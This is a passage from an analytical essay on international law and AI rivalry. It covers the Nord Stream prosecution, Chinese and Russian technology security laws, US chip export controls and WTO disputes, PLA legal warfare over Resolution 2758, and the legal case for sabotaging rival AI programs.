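He was right about the delay. Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations in 2024 without naming a suspect, and the first trial opened in Hamburg in October 2026. But Germany did not suppress evidence that embarrassed an ally. In December 2025 its Federal Court of Justice found it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the attack, in wording that pointed to Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *German Court Says Ukraine Linked to Nord Stream Explosions*. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Ukrainian state agencies commissioned the attack, according to Meduza's *Germany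 has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky denies that Ukraine was involved.

The defendant, former Ukrainian officer Serhii Kuznietsov, faces charges including causing an explosion and being an accomplice to war crimes. The court refused to end the trial on 27 October, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026). His lawyers say he was in Ukraine at the time of the explosion. According to DW, they had also argued that international law would treat him as a soldier attacking enemy infrastructure.

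This argument is serious because Russia had invaded Ukraine and Ukraine could lawfully hit Russian military targets. Germany's Federal Court, the Bundesgerichtshof, rejected it. According to Babel's *German court keeps Ukrainian veteran Serhiy Kuznetsov in custody*, the court reasoned that the pipelines were civilian objects and that a soldier's legal protection for acts of war does not extend to covert operations. The Bundesgerichtshof (2025) also denied Kuznetsov the immunity that usually covers official acts, making an exception for violence that an intelligence service directs and that affects another state's sovereignty.

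The court was thinking of Germany's sovereignty, but China or Russia could use the same reasoning if either caught a foreign agent who had damaged a data centre. The agent could not escape prosecution by proving that a government had given the order.

### If the strict rule applied to everyone

Western governments accuse both countries of many operations that China's rule would forbid. In August 2025 the United States and its allies said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had been entering networks around the world since at least 2021. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025) that China opposes hacking and rejects politically motivated disinformation. Weeks earlier, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), the ministry had endorsed a report accusing the United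 States of attacks routed through countries such as Germany and Singapore.

The accusations against Russia involve more damage. Schmitt and Pakkam mention the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which came mostly from Russian territory. Britain and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and cost companies worldwide billions of dollars. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six named Russian officers over this and other attacks, and gave detailed technical evidence. Moscow denied involvement throughout.

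If these accusations are true, China's rule would make China a frequent lawbreaker. Its victims would not need to show any damage, only that Chinese agents had entered their networks without permission. They could then take countermeasures, such as disrupting the servers the hackers used. Russia would be in the same position, unless it persuaded other states that they must meet its standard of proof before responding.

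By denying covert operations, both governments can continue them without disputing the rule against them. China's denials are therefore consistent with its 2021 paper, but they would be harder to maintain if officials began to explain the operations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to doing so at a private meeting in Geneva, where they linked intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning.

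## Technology security laws and the claimed right to development

China and Russia both treat AI as part of their national security. China has written this view into its laws since 2015. It also claims a right to development and accuses the United States of violating that right with export controls. Russia puts more emphasis on "technological sovereignty", its aim of controlling critical technologies without depending on unfriendly states. These policies matter to the law on the use of force because they indicate what each government would say it had lost if someone wrecked one of its laboratories.

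### China's 2015 National Security Law

Xi introduced the concept of comprehensive national security in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new Communist Party commission. It covers the economy, technology, culture and many other fields as well as defence, and gives first priority to the party's hold on power. China's official English translations use the phrase "holistic approach".

The legislature turned the concept into law on 1 July 2015. In DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), Article 2 defines national security as the absence of danger or threat to the regime, sovereignty, unity, territory, public welfare, sustained economic and social development, and "other major State interests", together with the capacity to maintain that condition. The Hong Kong government translates the condition as being "relatively free from danger",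 which is a less absolute standard. The last item on the list still lets the government add almost any other interest.

Four articles matter most for technology:

- **Article 11** gives every citizen, company and organisation a duty to safeguard national security.
- **Article 24** tells the state to speed up the development of home-grown, controllable technologies in important fields and to keep major projects secure.
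- **Article 25** requires core network technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be secure and controllable, and tells the state to punish hacking.
- **Article 59** sets up security reviews of foreign investment, core technologies, network products and anything else that may affect national security.

Article 59 has had the most visible effect on foreign companies. In May 2023, after a review of this kind, Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory chip company.

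Article 11 makes it harder for Beijing to describe a private AI laboratory as purely commercial, since the company that owns it has a legal duty to protect the state. But every company has that duty, so an attacker would need evidence of what the laboratory did for the government.

### AI in the 2025 white paper and later texts

The 2015 law does not mention AI, but the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) lists it among twenty domains of national security, along with food, finance, the deep sea and the polar regions. In the paper, the government promises to concentrate national resources on technologies such as high-end chips and industrial software, and to prepare early for advances in AI. The government also presents AI as a source of risks that the state must regulate.

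In the Chinese version of the white paper, the government admits that other countries still control some of the key technologies China needs. The English version omits this sentence. This admission of weakness is good evidence of what worries the government, and it explains the emphasis on self-reliance better than the paragraphs about national strength do.

The white paper also denies that the government stretches security too far or seeks absolute security. The length of its list of security fields makes that hard to accept, although what a government restricts in the name of security is a better test than how many fields it names.

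China has since made AI more prominent in its laws and plans. In October 2025 it amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen safety supervision. Also in October 2025, the party leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software by 2030.

A year later the United States told its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that China places "equal emphasis on development and security" in AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The objection is weak as a legal complaint, since a government can generally choose its own suppliers. China had also gone further against Micron by barring some private companies from buying its products.

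### Technological sovereignty in Russia

Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019. One of its principles was technological sovereignty, which meant that Russia should be sufficiently independent in AI, mainly by preferring domestic technology. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies stopped selling it advanced chips, and independence became necessary.

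In March 2022 Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software at critical infrastructure facilities by January 2025. A government policy document of May 2023 defined technological sovereignty as having critical technologies under national control, with Russia's own lines of development and the means to manufacture products based on them. Parliament passed a law on technology policy in December 2024.

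Putin revised the AI strategy in February 2024. By 2030, Russia is to increase its AI computing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) and its number of AI graduates from about 3,000 a year to 15,500. In November 2025 Putin said Russia could not allow itself to depend critically on foreign AI systems, and called for a national body to coordinate the work.

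Russia has fewer general rules than China about what counts as a security matter in technology, and its policy concentrates on replacing imports. It is also less inclined to speak of a right to development, which is consistent with its main complaint being about sanctions imposed during a war.

### The size of the two programs

Russia's target of one exaflop is modest. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would meet it at the numerical precision common in AI work, or about 15,000 at the higher precision usual for scientific supercomputers. The largest American sites hold hundreds of thousands of comparable chips.

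China's AI program is far bigger than Russia's. In January 2026 China's industry ministry reported more than 6,000 AI companies and a core AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $170 billion, in 2025. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) describes China and the United States as the two leading powers in AI, and few people would include Russia with them.

Sovereign equality gives the smaller program the same legal protection as the larger one. But an attacker who claimed to be stopping a decisive lead in AI would have far more trouble making that claim about Russia than about China.

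### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The United States began its current controls on 7 October 2022. The aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips, according to a note in an American law journal, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023). It has changed the rules repeatedly since then:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to send China advanced chips and the equipment to make them |
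| October 2023 | New performance thresholds, and licences required for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo |
| January 2025 | The "AI Diffusion Rule" extends licensing to much of the world; in May the government says it will not enforce it |
| January 2026 | Applications to send China chips up to about the level of the H200 get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial |
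| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that the rule based on a company's headquarters still applies |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote use of chips in foreign data centres, and licences required for five more countries |

The changes of October 2023 closed an obvious loophole in the first rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* lists them among measures against circumvention. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the headquarters requirement stayed in force when the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers the controls, told exporters to keep applying for licences.

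The relaxation of January 2026 came with conditions. The main limit in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is on "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip must score below 21,000, and the H200 scores about 15,800. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers, and they must not lengthen the wait for American buyers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

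Remote use was the main gap left in US export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain still open to Chinese companies. For example, if a Malaysian firm buys 5,000 advanced chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a laboratory in Hangzhou, the laboratory can train a model without any chip entering China.

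The bureau said the rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). The rule requires data centres and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, and companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get them.

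Xi and Trump met three days later without settling the dispute. They had previously extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### China's legal objections

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also accused the United States of overstretching national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

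Most of this is political language, but China made a formal legal case when it complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. WTO members must generally treat each other's trade alike, and they may not ban exports or require licenses for them except in listed circumstances. An American company can send a chip to Germany far more easily than to China, so the American export policy is discriminatory on its face, and the United States needs an exception to defend it.

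The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The situations listed in the article include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and action taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies and that the WTO cannot review the decision.

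WTO panels have rejected the argument that the WTO cannot review a state's security decisions. A panel first did so in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. Russia had made the argument with American support, but the panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It found that one did and ruled for Russia. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs in a case that China had brought. China filed its chip complaint three days later.

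China's complaint has produced no ruling. Even if China won, the United States could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

China would probably have a weaker case on chips than on steel. Advanced chips have obvious military uses, and China has a policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and its armed forces. The United States can therefore plausibly argue that exports of at least the most powerful chips would supply a military establishment. That argument is harder to make for controls on ordinary commercial computing.

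The evidence supports China's account of American motives. American officials usually stress military risks, but in the January 2026 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security also cites the need to maintain "technological superiority", and says the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. *Where the Chips Fall*, an American study from CSIS, describes the controls of 2022 to 2024 as an attempt to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac". Xiao writes that China sees such measures as denying its "legitimate right to technological progress". But wanting to stay ahead of a rival is not illegal in itself, so China still has to identify a rule that the controls break.

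### The right to refuse to sell

Outside the WTO, the United States has the stronger legal position. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), Nicaragua also complained about an American trade embargo. The International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to, and declined to treat the embargo as a breach of the rule of non-intervention, but found that it violated a friendship treaty between the two countries.

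If a total embargo against a small, poor country was not unlawful intervention, it is difficult to see how a partial embargo on chips for China could be. China might argue that the cases differ because the United States has become much more important to the supply of an essential technology, but dependence on a supplier does not create a duty to supply. China also could not point to any American demand that it change its political system in return for chips.

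The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is stronger. The United States is controlling its own trade when it refuses to export a chip from California, but it is also regulating business between foreigners when it restricts foreign products made with American technology or what a Malaysian company may do with chips it already owns. The United States replies that it can attach conditions to the sale of American technology and that the buyers accept them. This is reasonable for a new contract, but less so when the United States changes the conditions after the sale.

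China has also refused chips it could have bought. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. This fits a policy of self-reliance, but it weakens the claim that only American controls keep China from getting the technology it needs.

### China's own export controls

In the 2025 white paper, China opposes the "abuse" of export controls, not the controls themselves, and lists its own Export Control Law among the measures that protect its security. Article 48 of that law allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to endanger China's security or interests.

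China has used its export controls increasingly often. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earth metals. In October 2025 it announced rules that would require a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

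Those last rules met every definition of long-arm jurisdiction that China has applied to the United States. China suspended them in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with Trump.

China has also changed its legal justification for export limits. It defended its earlier limits on rare earths as conservation, but lost a WTO case over them in 2014. It now cites national security, the exception it accuses the United States of abusing.

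The white paper describes China's response to American tariffs as an exercise of its "lawful right to self-defense". The Chinese text uses *zhengdang fangwei*, a criminal-law term for a person's justified defence against an attacker. This is not a claim under Article 51 of the UN Charter, whose Chinese text uses *ziwei*, the word China uses in naming its wars of 1962 and 1979. Even as a claim about trade, it is doubtful, because WTO members have agreed not to retaliate against a breach of WTO rules without the organisation's authorisation.

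### Russia's objections to sanctions

Russia argues that only the Security Council may impose sanctions, and its joint declarations with China support most of that argument. In the 2025 declaration, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments also claim that states have a right to conduct "normal economic and trade cooperation" and warn that additional sanctions can undermine those the Council has adopted.

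International law recognises no such general right. If it did, Russia would have violated that right in 2022, when it banned exports of more than 200 types of product and restricted sales of neon, a gas that chipmakers use.

Western governments can also justify their sanctions on Russia as a response to an invasion that the General Assembly has condemned, a justification the United States lacks for its chip controls on China. Refusing to sell chips to Russia is mostly retorsion and needs no such justification. If it does break WTO rules, Western governments can invoke the exception for an emergency in international relations, which the war clearly is. Russia won its own WTO case in 2019 by invoking the same exception over its earlier conflict with Ukraine. Russia has a stronger objection to the freezing of its central bank reserves, because state immunity protects those assets and lawyers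 still disagree about whether countries other than the victim may take countermeasures.

### The right to development at the United Nations

The phrase "right to development" comes from a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 8 states abstaining. Under the declaration, "every human person and all peoples" may take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and enjoy its benefits. States have a right and a duty to make policies for this purpose, and a duty to cooperate with one another.

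China has altered the idea by claiming the right to development for itself. In the 2025 white paper, it tells the United States not to deprive it of the "legitimate right to development" in order to preserve an American lead. The declaration makes the individual its central subject and does not oblige any state to sell a particular technology. China's claim still has some basis, because the declaration links the right to development with self-determination, and a people usually pursues development through its government.

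In 2021 China proposed a General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. It expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urges states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their obligations. This is China's most direct attempt to turn the right to development into an argument against export controls. The resolution passed, but fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. More than fifty, mostly Western countries and their partners, voted against it because they feared it would weaken arrangements to stop the spread of weapons. Because the vote was so divided, the resolution is poor evidence of a customary rule.

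China's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity won much broader support. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, and the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI a few months earlier. The Chinese resolution covers only non-military AI and calls for help to developing countries and a non-discriminatory business environment. The United States kept restricting chip exports, so it evidently did not think that co-sponsoring the resolution committed it to stop.

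None of these texts is binding. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, although they can help prove a customary rule if states vote for them because they believe they express the law. A draft treaty on the right to development has been before the Assembly since 2023. The African regional human rights charter contains a binding right to development, but China and Russia are not parties to it.

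No treaty creates a right to develop AI for peaceful purposes, and none requires a government to limit its AI program or open it to inspectors. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and in return most of its members promise not to build weapons and accept inspections. The Security Council relied on a similar right when it condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor.

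Beijing and Moscow have a better legal argument than the right to development. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. If a state may build tanks without its neighbours' consent, it may also build data centres, including military ones.

### A domestic matter and a security asset

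China and Russia describe AI in two ways for different purposes. When they affirm that every country may choose its own path of development, they treat AI as part of economic and technological policy, which a state may decide for itself. Sabotage meant to force a government to abandon its AI program would then be a clear case of unlawful intervention, even if it did too little damage to count as an armed attack. Export controls would be much harder to classify as unlawful intervention.

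The two governments justify subsidies, secrecy and security reviews by describing AI as essential to national security, but this description also helps a rival argue that their AI programs are a threat. China's policy of sharing technology with its armed forces supports that argument better than the white paper's list of twenty domains, because the list also includes non-military domains such as food. Putin's 2017 statement to students that whoever led in AI would rule the world supports it even more strongly.

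Such statements may be evidence that a program has military value or that a government has large ambitions. They do not show that the government has decided to attack anyone, and even the broad reading of anticipatory self-defence requires such a decision. American officials use similar language. The November 2026 chip rule refers to "American super intelligence technology". If a security label were enough to make a program a lawful target, American laboratories would be lawful targets too. Xiao describes this rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look threatening to the other.

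China has also made it politically riskier to interfere with its development. The Chinese text of the white paper calls the right to development one of the "red lines" of national security, which the English version softens to a "non-negotiable aspect". The white paper says any attempt to undermine that right will meet "a resolute and strong counteraction". Taiwan is also a red line, and the government explicitly refuses to renounce force there, but it makes no such statement about development. So far it has answered export controls with its own export controls, tariffs and regulatory investigations. Those responses are a poor guide to what it would do if someone destroyed a data centre, because China can respond to losing access to foreign chips by trying to make its own, as it has been doing since 2022.

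## Legal warfare in the People's Liberation Army

Legal warfare is the PLA's use of legal argument to justify its own acts and constrain an opponent. It is one of the "Three Warfares", along with public opinion warfare, which works through news media, films and books, and psychological warfare, which tries to weaken an enemy's will and make its commanders doubt themselves. China's doctrine of active defence depends on convincing others that the enemy struck first, and legal warfare is one way to convince them.

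### The regulations and the textbooks

On 5 December 2003 China issued regulations on the PLA's political work, which covers party loyalty, morale and propaganda. The regulations required the General Political Department to carry out the Three Warfares, according to *Winning Without Fighting* (Cheng, 2012), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The United States had invaded Iraq nine months earlier, and Chinese officers had watched it use old UN resolutions to justify the war.

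In 2005 the Central Military Commission approved guidelines for each of the Three Warfares, which made all three part of training. The guidelines remain secret, so the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* relies on textbooks. China revised the political work regulations in 2010 and again in February 2021. Two Taiwanese colonels analysed the latest version in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」* (陳 and 莊 2021) without having its full text. They doubted that it mentioned "cognitive warfare", a newer term that overlaps with the Three Warfares, but thought the idea mattered more in practice than the regulations. One of them, Chen Chin-ping, had concluded in 2018 that responsibility for legal warfare had passed from the officers who run propaganda to the Central Military Commission's political and legal affairs commission.

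The textbooks are therefore the main evidence, though the Jamestown Foundation warns against treating them as official doctrine.

### Before, during and after a war

The fullest Chinese text on legal warfare in English is *Legal Warfare: 100 Cases*, a 619-page training book that the PLA's press published in 2004. A US Air Force research institute released a translation in May 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), the book says that legal warfare is "not simply aimed at achieving legal victory" but is meant to help win the war, and that it does not depend on winning in court.

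One Chinese author, whom Cheng quotes, sums up the aim of legal warfare as "using the law to constrain the enemy". Much of this work takes place before any fighting. Chinese writers want the government to pass suitable laws and publicise them abroad, so that foreigners come to accept China's view of the law. They also want military lawyers, as well as scholars whose international reputations will give their opinions weight in other countries.

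A 2006 study volume from the PLA's National Defense University describes three kinds of legal operation for when a conflict approaches or begins. In legal deterrence, China warns opponents that it is watching them for violations of the law of armed conflict. In a legal strike, it accuses them of particular violations. In a legal counterattack, it argues that the enemy has distorted the law and compares the enemy's conduct unfavourably with its own. All three are meant to make the enemy's soldiers hesitate and its allies distance themselves. After the war, lawyers would help settle borders, deal with prisoners and war crimes charges, and use courts to stabilise occupied territory.

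Cheng suggests how China might use these ideas to deter third parties. For example, someone could ask a Japanese court to rule that supplying fuel to American warships violates Japan's constitution. American planners would then have to bring more of their own fuel, even if the case eventually failed. This is Cheng's scenario, not a Chinese plan. Cheng also thinks that local activists with no link to Beijing might bring such cases. This makes the theory hard to test, because an ordinary environmental lawsuit would look the same.

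The 2004 text gives an example from 1958 that the PLA teaches as a classic of legal warfare. While shelling Kinmen, an island that Taiwan's government held just off the mainland, China declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and demanded that American ships ask permission to enter it. The United States then recognised only three miles. Twelve miles later became the standard limit under the 1982 law of the sea convention, although most maritime powers still reject the demand for permission.

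### The claim about Resolution 2758

China's campaign over General Assembly Resolution 2758 is the best current case to compare with these texts. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise Beijing's delegates as China's only legitimate representatives and to expel those of Chiang Kai-shek, whose government had fled to Taiwan in 1949. The resolution does not mention Taiwan.

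Beijing says that it nevertheless settles the matter. The fullest version of the argument is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025):

1. In 1949 a new government replaced the old one within the same state, so it inherited all of China's territory, including Taiwan.
2. In 1971 the Assembly gave that government the seat of the whole of China, and left no room for a second Chinese seat.
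3. The UN has since referred to Taiwan as a province of China, and its Secretariat's lawyers have written that the province has "no separate status".
4. China has diplomatic relations with 183 countries on the basis of the one-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The principle is therefore a basic norm of international relations.
5. Anyone who calls Taiwan's status undetermined is challenging both China's sovereignty and the authority of the UN.

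The first step assumes the conclusion. If Taiwan was Chinese territory in 1949, the resolution is not needed to prove it, and if it was not, a vote on who sits in China's seat did not transfer Taiwan to China. The ministry partly admits this when it calls the one-China principle the "premise and foundation" of the resolution and dates the settlement of Taiwan's status to 1945, when Japan surrendered.

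The second step is better, because the Assembly may decide who represents a member, and after 1971 Taiwan's government could not claim to represent China. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has given two accounts of what happened to the American proposal to seat both governments. In the September 2025 paper, it correctly says that the proposal never came to a vote. In a text on its website that November, it says that the Assembly "overwhelmingly rejected" proposals for dual representation. The difference matters because a rejection would be evidence that states had considered a separate seat for Taiwan and refused it.

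The third and fourth steps rely on practice. The Secretariat's legal opinions guide its own staff and do not bind governments. The 183 countries also did not all agree to the same thing. The United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position and Canada "takes note" of it, wording that diplomats chose so as not to endorse it.

### The laws, the repetition and the replies

China had written its claim to Taiwan into domestic law long before the 2025 paper. Its 1992 law on the territorial sea lists Taiwan as Chinese land. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for the use of force, and the National Security Law of 2015 includes people in Taiwan in the duty to protect China's unity. The Washington Times reports that Chinese authorities have since opened criminal investigations of Taiwanese officials.

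A state cannot acquire territory by passing a law that claims it. Beijing makes much the same objection when Washington cites its own Taiwan Relations Act as a reason to sell arms to Taiwan. Cheng notes that Beijing sees this as using domestic law to justify interference in China's affairs.

Chinese diplomats repeat the argument constantly. Wang Yi, then foreign minister, told the General Assembly in September 2022 that the one-China principle had become a basic norm. China's position paper on Resolution 2758 came out three years later, just after several American lawmakers had accused Beijing of misrepresenting the resolution, according to *China issues position paper on UNGA Resolution 2758* (2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Two weeks after that, China's ambassador to Namibia published *The United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 Brooks No Challenge* (Zhao,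 2025) in a local newspaper. Namibia has no role in the dispute but can vote in the Assembly. Beijing may be trying to accumulate statements that it can later cite as the general opinion of states.

Taiwan's government answers that the resolution deals only with China's representation. The government's *Taiwan’s rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (2022) adds that the resolution neither makes Taiwan part of the People's Republic nor allows Beijing to speak for Taiwan at the UN. Taiwan's foreign ministry called the 2025 paper's reading "absurd and ridiculous", according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry also accused Beijing of trying to create a legal basis for invasion, according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan denounces China for distorting UN Resolution 2758* (2025). In 2024, the US State Department said that the resolution does not endorse the one-China principle or reflect a consensus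 for it, and the European Parliament passed a resolution rejecting China's interpretation.

Lawyers writing for Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, also found no support for the principle in the resolution. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* describes a Chinese campaign to reinterpret the text. The study discloses that Taiwan's foreign ministry partly funded it. Both governments are therefore promoting legal scholarship that suits them, though the funding does not make the study wrong.

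The position paper does not mention the use of force, so Taipei's accusation is an inference, though a reasonable one. The paper supports Beijing's position that Taiwan is an internal matter, which would help Beijing describe American aid to the island as intervention. A government that has repeated China's formula for years would find it awkward to object. This is close to what the textbooks recommend before a war. But the foreign ministry runs the campaign, and it has the ordinary diplomatic aim of keeping Taiwan out of international organisations. No public document shows the PLA directing it.

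### Manipulation or advocacy

Cheng thinks Chinese legal warfare differs from anything the United States does. American officers mostly worry about legal accusations against themselves, while Chinese writers want to take the offensive. The PLA also has political officers at every level who can coordinate legal accusations with military operations, whereas in Washington such accusations usually come from diplomats. Cheng traces the difference to an old Chinese view of law as a tool for rulers rather than a limit on them.

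The cultural explanation is the weakest part of Cheng's account, because he describes PLA writers as believing that everyone treats international law this way, and illustrates the belief with Clausewitz, a Prussian, who thought that law barely restrained war. PLA analysts regard the United States as a leading practitioner of legal warfare. They cite the UN authorisation it obtained for the 1991 Gulf War, its reliance on NATO's approval over Kosovo, and its 2003 warning to Iraqi generals that they would be prosecuted if they used weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that Iraq won the legal argument in 2003, by helping to deny Washington a UN authorisation, but did not benefit from it.

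Western writers use the term "lawfare", which Charles Dunlap, an American military lawyer, popularised in 2001 and later defined as "using—or misusing—law as a substitute for traditional military means". The American command for the Pacific, USPACOM, set up a "counter-lawfare" effort to track and answer opponents' legal claims. A contributor to Small Wars Journal wants military lawyers at the centre of an American strategy that includes offensive lawfare. Cheng judges the law of the sea convention instrumentally, advising Washington to stay out of it because China could use it against the American navy.

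The literature on the threat also comes from a narrow range of writers. Lawyers and people connected with military and government legal offices produce most of it, according to *Is Lawfare for Lawyers?*, an essay published by the Lieber Institute. Some American lawyers object to the word "lawfare" because it can make any inconvenient lawsuit sound like an attack.

Military lawyers may serve a different purpose in the PLA than in NATO forces. In NATO's Kosovo campaign, lawyers from several countries reviewed targets and disagreed about which were lawful, which slowed the bombing. Such legal advice can stop an operation. The National Defense University's 2015 strategy textbook lists four principles for legal warfare. The first makes the national interest "the highest standard", but the second is to respect the basic principles of the law. The other two are to centre the work on military operations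 and to apply legal norms flexibly. A lawyer who followed the first principle strictly could never tell a commander that a useful attack was illegal. However, the principles are guidance on argument and are poor evidence of how the PLA's legal advisers review targets.

American practice may also be changing. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) describes a group of American military lawyers who are developing a version of the law of armed conflict for a large war against an opponent such as China. Their approach resembles PLA legal warfare in that they are settling what the law permits before the war in which they expect to need it.

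The methods of legal warfare are mostly ordinary advocacy. China stands out more for its organisation, since it made legal argument a named form of combat, put it in regulations and taught it to officers. This doctrine does not make any particular Chinese argument false. The argument from Resolution 2758 is weak because it treats a decision about representation at the United Nations as a decision about territory, not because the PLA practises legal warfare.

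### Russian practice

Russia has published no doctrine like the Three Warfares that makes legal warfare a separate branch of military work, but its practice is similar. By issuing passports in South Ossetia and recognizing the Donbas republics, Russia created the legal facts on which it later relied. It recognized the Donbas republics only three days before it invaded, whereas China has been building its case on Taiwan for decades. Without a published Russian doctrine, it is harder to tell how far lawyers planned these steps in advance and how far they justified a political decision already made.

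### How a PLA officer might read a foreign legal argument

Suppose an American law professor, meaning to contribute to a debate, publishes an article arguing that a state may lawfully sabotage a rival's AI program if the program is close to a dangerous breakthrough. No Chinese military text available in English deals with such a case, so any account of how Chinese officers would react is inference.

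An officer who had studied the Three Warfares would have reason to see the article as preparation for an attack. The officer would have learned that a competent power builds its legal case before it fights, and that the United States is good at this. The professor's independence might not reassure the officer, because Chinese writers recommend cultivating scholars with international reputations. The officer would be more suspicious if a former official wrote the article, if several articles appeared in the same month, or if one appeared during a crisis over Taiwan.

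The officer could still take the article's reasoning seriously, since a legal counterattack requires finding the mistakes in an argument, and the 2015 textbook calls for a close understanding of international law. But an officer who treated the article as an enemy operation would be less likely to change their mind because of it, however good its argument was.

Cheng advises American analysts to treat a surge in Chinese legal activity as a possible warning of military action. Chinese analysts could read American law journals the same way. An article meant to show that sabotage could be lawful and limited might then persuade them that someone was planning it, and give China a reason to guard the laboratories more closely or move the work elsewhere.

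## How Beijing and Moscow would answer a legal case for attacking their AI programs

No government has yet told the Security Council that it has a legal right to attack a rival's AI program. The published arguments for such attacks come from AI researchers, think tanks and lawyers. They fall into four groups: that the danger is imminent, that quiet sabotage is not force, that humanity needs protecting, and that a treaty could authorise the attack. China and Russia have answered similar arguments over Iraq, Kosovo, Libya and Iran, so their replies are partly predictable.

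### The published arguments

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will meet any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their chapter on deterrence includes a ladder of escalating attacks but does not appeal to the UN Charter, and they deny advocating attacks. A government that carried out such attacks would need a legal basis for them.

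Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) came closer to a legal claim in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They wrote that seeking dominance through superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, "can be considered an act of war". They argued that critics who call threats of sabotage coercive are mistaking "self-defense for aggression". They cite no treaty or judgment for this, and the Charter's test for self-defense is whether an armed attack has occurred, not whether there has been an "act of war", a term it does not use.

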